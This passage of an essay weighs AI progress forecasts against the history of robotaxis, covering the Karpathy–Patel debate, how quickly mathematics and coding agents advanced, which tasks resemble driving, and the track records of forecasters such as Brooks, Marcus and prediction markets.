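Karpathy expected the same "march of nines" wherever mistakes are expensive. A bug in production software, unlike one in a hobby project, can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he thought the possible harm from bad code was almost unbounded. Patel added that people make a driving mistake about once every seven years, and that a coding agent would do the equivalent amount of work much sooner because it writes constantly. A thousand copies running day and night would do seven years of work in two and a half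 days.

Karpathy also expected delays from causes that have little to do with the technology, such as law, insurance and public hostility. People have put traffic cones on Waymos, and he wondered what the equivalent would be for an AI office worker. He suspected that agents, like robotaxis, would have human helpers whom customers never see.

### Patel's objections

Patel suggested that large models already have the common sense that early driving software lacked. If so, moving one into a new occupation should be like moving a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted that the models have enough common sense, but he granted that a special-purpose system may be harder to build in one way, because it doesn't emerge from more general work that developers are already doing at scale.

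Waymo's experience since then supports both of them. Waymo has taken between seven and 20 months to open a new city, much as Patel's comparison implies. But the same cars failed on freeways, which differ from city streets much more than Dallas differs from Houston. For AI, some new occupations will probably be more like a new city and others more like a freeway.

Patel's next objection was about cost. Every additional robotaxi needs a car, while another copy of a model needs only computing time, and the developer can spread the cost of training over all the copies. Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. Cheap copying is a good reason to expect AI software to spread quickly once it works, but it doesn't help developers get the software working. It also means that a mistake in the software can spread just as quickly.

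Finally, a car has to react at once, which limits the size of its model. Patel guessed that driving models have tens of millions of parameters, which roughly matches the model sizes in Waymo's scaling study. An agent writing a report can use a far bigger model and think for an hour. Karpathy called this roughly right, though he expected computing costs to limit how long agents could think when millions of people use them.

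Karpathy largely accepted two of the three objections but still kept his estimate of a decade. His argument therefore depends mainly on how much general ability the models have and how serious their mistakes are.

### Is ten years late?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that ten years "is still not that much time" to prepare for machines that could do almost any job. He also thought it strange to expect the next ten years of AI to resemble the last ten, since investment had grown enormously and AI was already speeding up AI research. Karpathy described his timelines as five to ten times longer than those at San Francisco AI parties, but still optimistic compared with those of people who dismiss AI.

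Mowshowitz disagreed about robotaxis too, comparing them to Covid-19 in January 2020, when it was growing exponentially but most people had not yet noticed. Waymo had grown from 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, and he cited projections of about 500,000 a week by the end of 2025 and perhaps 1.5 million by the end of 2026.

Both projections look too high. Waymo was giving a little over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and probably no more than 640,000 in September, before it lost its freeway routes. That is still rapid growth, doubling about once a year, but early Covid outbreaks doubled in days. Mowshowitz puts American ride-hailing at roughly 100 million trips a week, and Waymo would need seven or eight years to match that if it kept doubling annually.

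### Mathematics moved much faster

Patel told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. In early 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026) explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* why he changed his mind that November.

By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Google's self-driving project, by comparison, took eight years to go from Brin's forecasts to a driverless service open to the public.

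AI also progressed quickly in software work. Patel cites Anthropic's report that its Claude models were leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. These agents were doing valuable work within a year of Karpathy's interview, although engineers could inspect the results before relying on them.

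Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI excels at. A laboratory can measure whether a new method trains a better model, so a system that tries thousands of ideas can make progress without deep new theory. As those systems became better researchers, they would build AI that is better at everything else.

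In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers Cindy Wu, who argued that most of the work lies in defining a measure that a system cannot game. Developers of driving software have had this problem, since models with lower prediction error have not reliably driven better. Patel replies that AI research has sounder measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also concedes that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but "can't be my video editor".

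Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will speed up its own development over the next three years and become enormously more capable as a result. He doubts that better AI could keep making rapid progress with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, close to the date implied by Patel's earlier 60% figure.

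Erdil's doubt about data has a parallel in driving, where developers could not list everything that happens on the road by reasoning alone. Generalising from robotaxis, as Karpathy does, may lead a forecaster to expect slow progress everywhere. Patel's forecast has the opposite problem, because generalising from mathematics may lead a forecaster to expect fast progress even in fields where researchers need years to find out whether an answer was right, and "every field" includes some of those.

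### Which tasks resemble driving?

Repeated attempts make a huge difference. Suppose a system succeeds only once in 100 tries. In mathematics, 500 tries would give it a 99% chance of at least one correct proof:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A proof checker, which is a program that verifies every step, can then pick out the correct proof, and the failures cost only computing time. The same system would be useless as a driver. Even one that completed 99.9% of its trips safely would have only a 61% chance of getting through 500 trips without a failure:

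0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.606

Repeated attempts help only if the checker is reliable. If 1% of attempts are right and the checker accepts all of those, about 91% of the answers it accepts will be right when it wrongly passes one bad answer in 1,000, but only about 9% when it passes one in ten. Software tests are less reliable than a proof checker but better than guessing, which is one reason to expect well-specified programming to advance faster than programming in which nobody can say exactly what the result should do.

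The table sorts some tasks roughly by these features:

| Task | Can a machine check the result cheaply? | Can the system try again? | Can a mistake do serious harm before anyone catches it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing a way to train AI | Mostly | Yes, at a price | Rarely |
| Writing software for live use | Partly | Yes, before release | Yes, after release |
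| Editing a video | No | Yes | No |
| Folding laundry | Mostly | Yes | Rarely |
| Driving passengers | No, rare failures take millions of miles to measure | Not after a crash | Yes |

A task can be hard to automate even when mistakes are harmless. In video editing, a bad cut hurts nobody, but a program can't easily judge whether the film is any good. In some physical work, mistakes are easier to fix than in driving. A robot that drops a shirt while folding laundry can pick it up again, and Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

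Whether a human reviews the work matters as much as the task itself. A coding agent whose work an engineer checks is comparable to a car with Level 2 driver assistance, which reached customers years before robotaxis did. An agent that changes a bank's live systems unsupervised is closer to Level 4. The coding agent can be useful even if it makes one mistake in 20, but the bank agent can't be useful at that error rate. Forecasters who predict when "agents" will arrive should therefore say whether they mean supervised or unsupervised ones.

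More capable AI could also shorten the wait for tasks that resemble driving, since it might need far fewer recordings than today's software. But it wouldn't speed up the road testing. Even with a perfect driver, a fleet covering 50 million miles a quarter would need over 16 months to drive the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock's test requires.

### How well did outsiders forecast robotaxis?

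Outsiders have made fewer wild errors than the developers, but they have erred in both directions.

| Forecast | Made | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users: 35% chance of fully autonomous cars by 2018 | Early 2016 | None | Too optimistic |
| Brooks: no driverless taxis in ten major US cities before 2025 | 2018 | Waymo had five in 2025 | Right |
| Brooks: no driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032 | 2018 | A very similar service in San Francisco by 2024 | Too pessimistic, though he disputes it |
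| Brooks: none in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | 2018 | Waymo in 15 US cities by October 2026 | Probably right |
| Marcus: Waymo's methods may not carry over to new places | October 2023 | 14 metropolitan areas by September 2026 | Too pessimistic |
| Good Judgment Open: 57% chance of Tesla service in two or three metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 | 2025 | Two | Right |
| Projection cited by Mowshowitz: 1.5 million Waymo rides a week by the end of 2026 | Late 2025 | At most about 640,000 in September | Very likely too optimistic |

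#### Rodney Brooks

Brooks, a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT and co-founded several robot companies, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he also checks 20 forecasts that executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

Most of his own forecasts give only the earliest date something could happen, which makes them easier to get right. A forecast of "no earlier than 2100" would look accurate for decades but be useless. Still, his dates for service in 10 and 50 cities were specific enough to be informative and far better than the industry's.

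Brooks's worst miss was his prediction that an ordinary taxi service using driverless cars would arrive no earlier than 2032. He acknowledges that San Francisco had a service that "looks and feels like" this eight years earlier. But he labels such cases "hemming and hawing" and doesn't count this one as an error, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo restricts where they stop.

The objection about remote staff is partly fair, since the industry did promise cars that needed no help. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, Brooks agreed to count services with remote staff towards his 50-city forecast, which he expected to win anyway. If he applied the same rule to his 2032 forecast, he would lose his main defence of it.

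Brooks's recent predictions have also been too pessimistic. He expected Waymo to reach ten major cities in 2026, and it had reached 15 cities by the end of October. In January he called Tesla's Cybercab "years away from any realistic deployment", but by early December Cybercabs were operating in Austin and Dallas. His broader warning about AI has held up even less well. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes his suggestion that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner.

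#### Gary Marcus

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was mostly right about the cause of the trouble. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (August 2023), he argued that nobody had solved edge cases after more than $100 billion of investment, and that expanding without a solution risked accidents. Cruise's pedestrian crash came within two months. He had made a similar argument in 2016, and expected similar trouble with automated doctors and home robots.

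He was less accurate about what would follow. In *I lost my license*, written that October as GM suspended Cruise, he repeated a rumour that Waymo needed hand-written rules for each small stretch of road, which might not work elsewhere. He thought reliable driverless cars would come "eventually", after fundamental research into AI that can reason. Waymo then expanded from two metropolitan areas to 14 without solving edge cases in general. It offered a useful service by relying on maps, remote staff and limits on where its cars drive.

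Marcus also left open whether AI agents able to organise people's lives would arrive only in the time of "our grandchildren or their children". Less than three years later, agents were leading a quarter of one laboratory's research work. Leading research isn't the same as organising a life, but it makes a wait of two generations look very unlikely.

#### Prediction platforms

Forecasting sites require people to state their beliefs as probabilities. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On the Metaculus question *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), the crowd gave a probability of 35%, for a score of 0.12. The crowd was too hopeful, but less so than Musk, who said in 2016 that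 complete autonomy was less than two years away.

Some of the apparent successes were easy because people could keep revising their forecasts until close to the deadline. The Metaculus crowd ended at 1% on whether an ordinary person could take a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour on January 1, 2024 (*On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take*, opened in December 2022), and at 1% on Barnett's (2020) *Longbets series* question about commercial driverless cars in Las Vegas by May 2024. Both forecasts were right. Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas 16 months after the May 2024 deadline, and Metaculus users later gave 85% to a rerun of the question for May 2029.

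The Good Judgment Open forecast of two or three Tesla areas probably benefited from late revisions too, and only 32 people took part. It was still far closer to the outcome than Musk's forecast for the same date.

Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on how the question is worded. Tesla began carrying invited passengers in Austin in June 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported that Polymarket, a betting site, had excluded invitation-only services from its question about the launch. A bettor could therefore have correctly predicted that Tesla would start giving rides that month and still have lost the bet.
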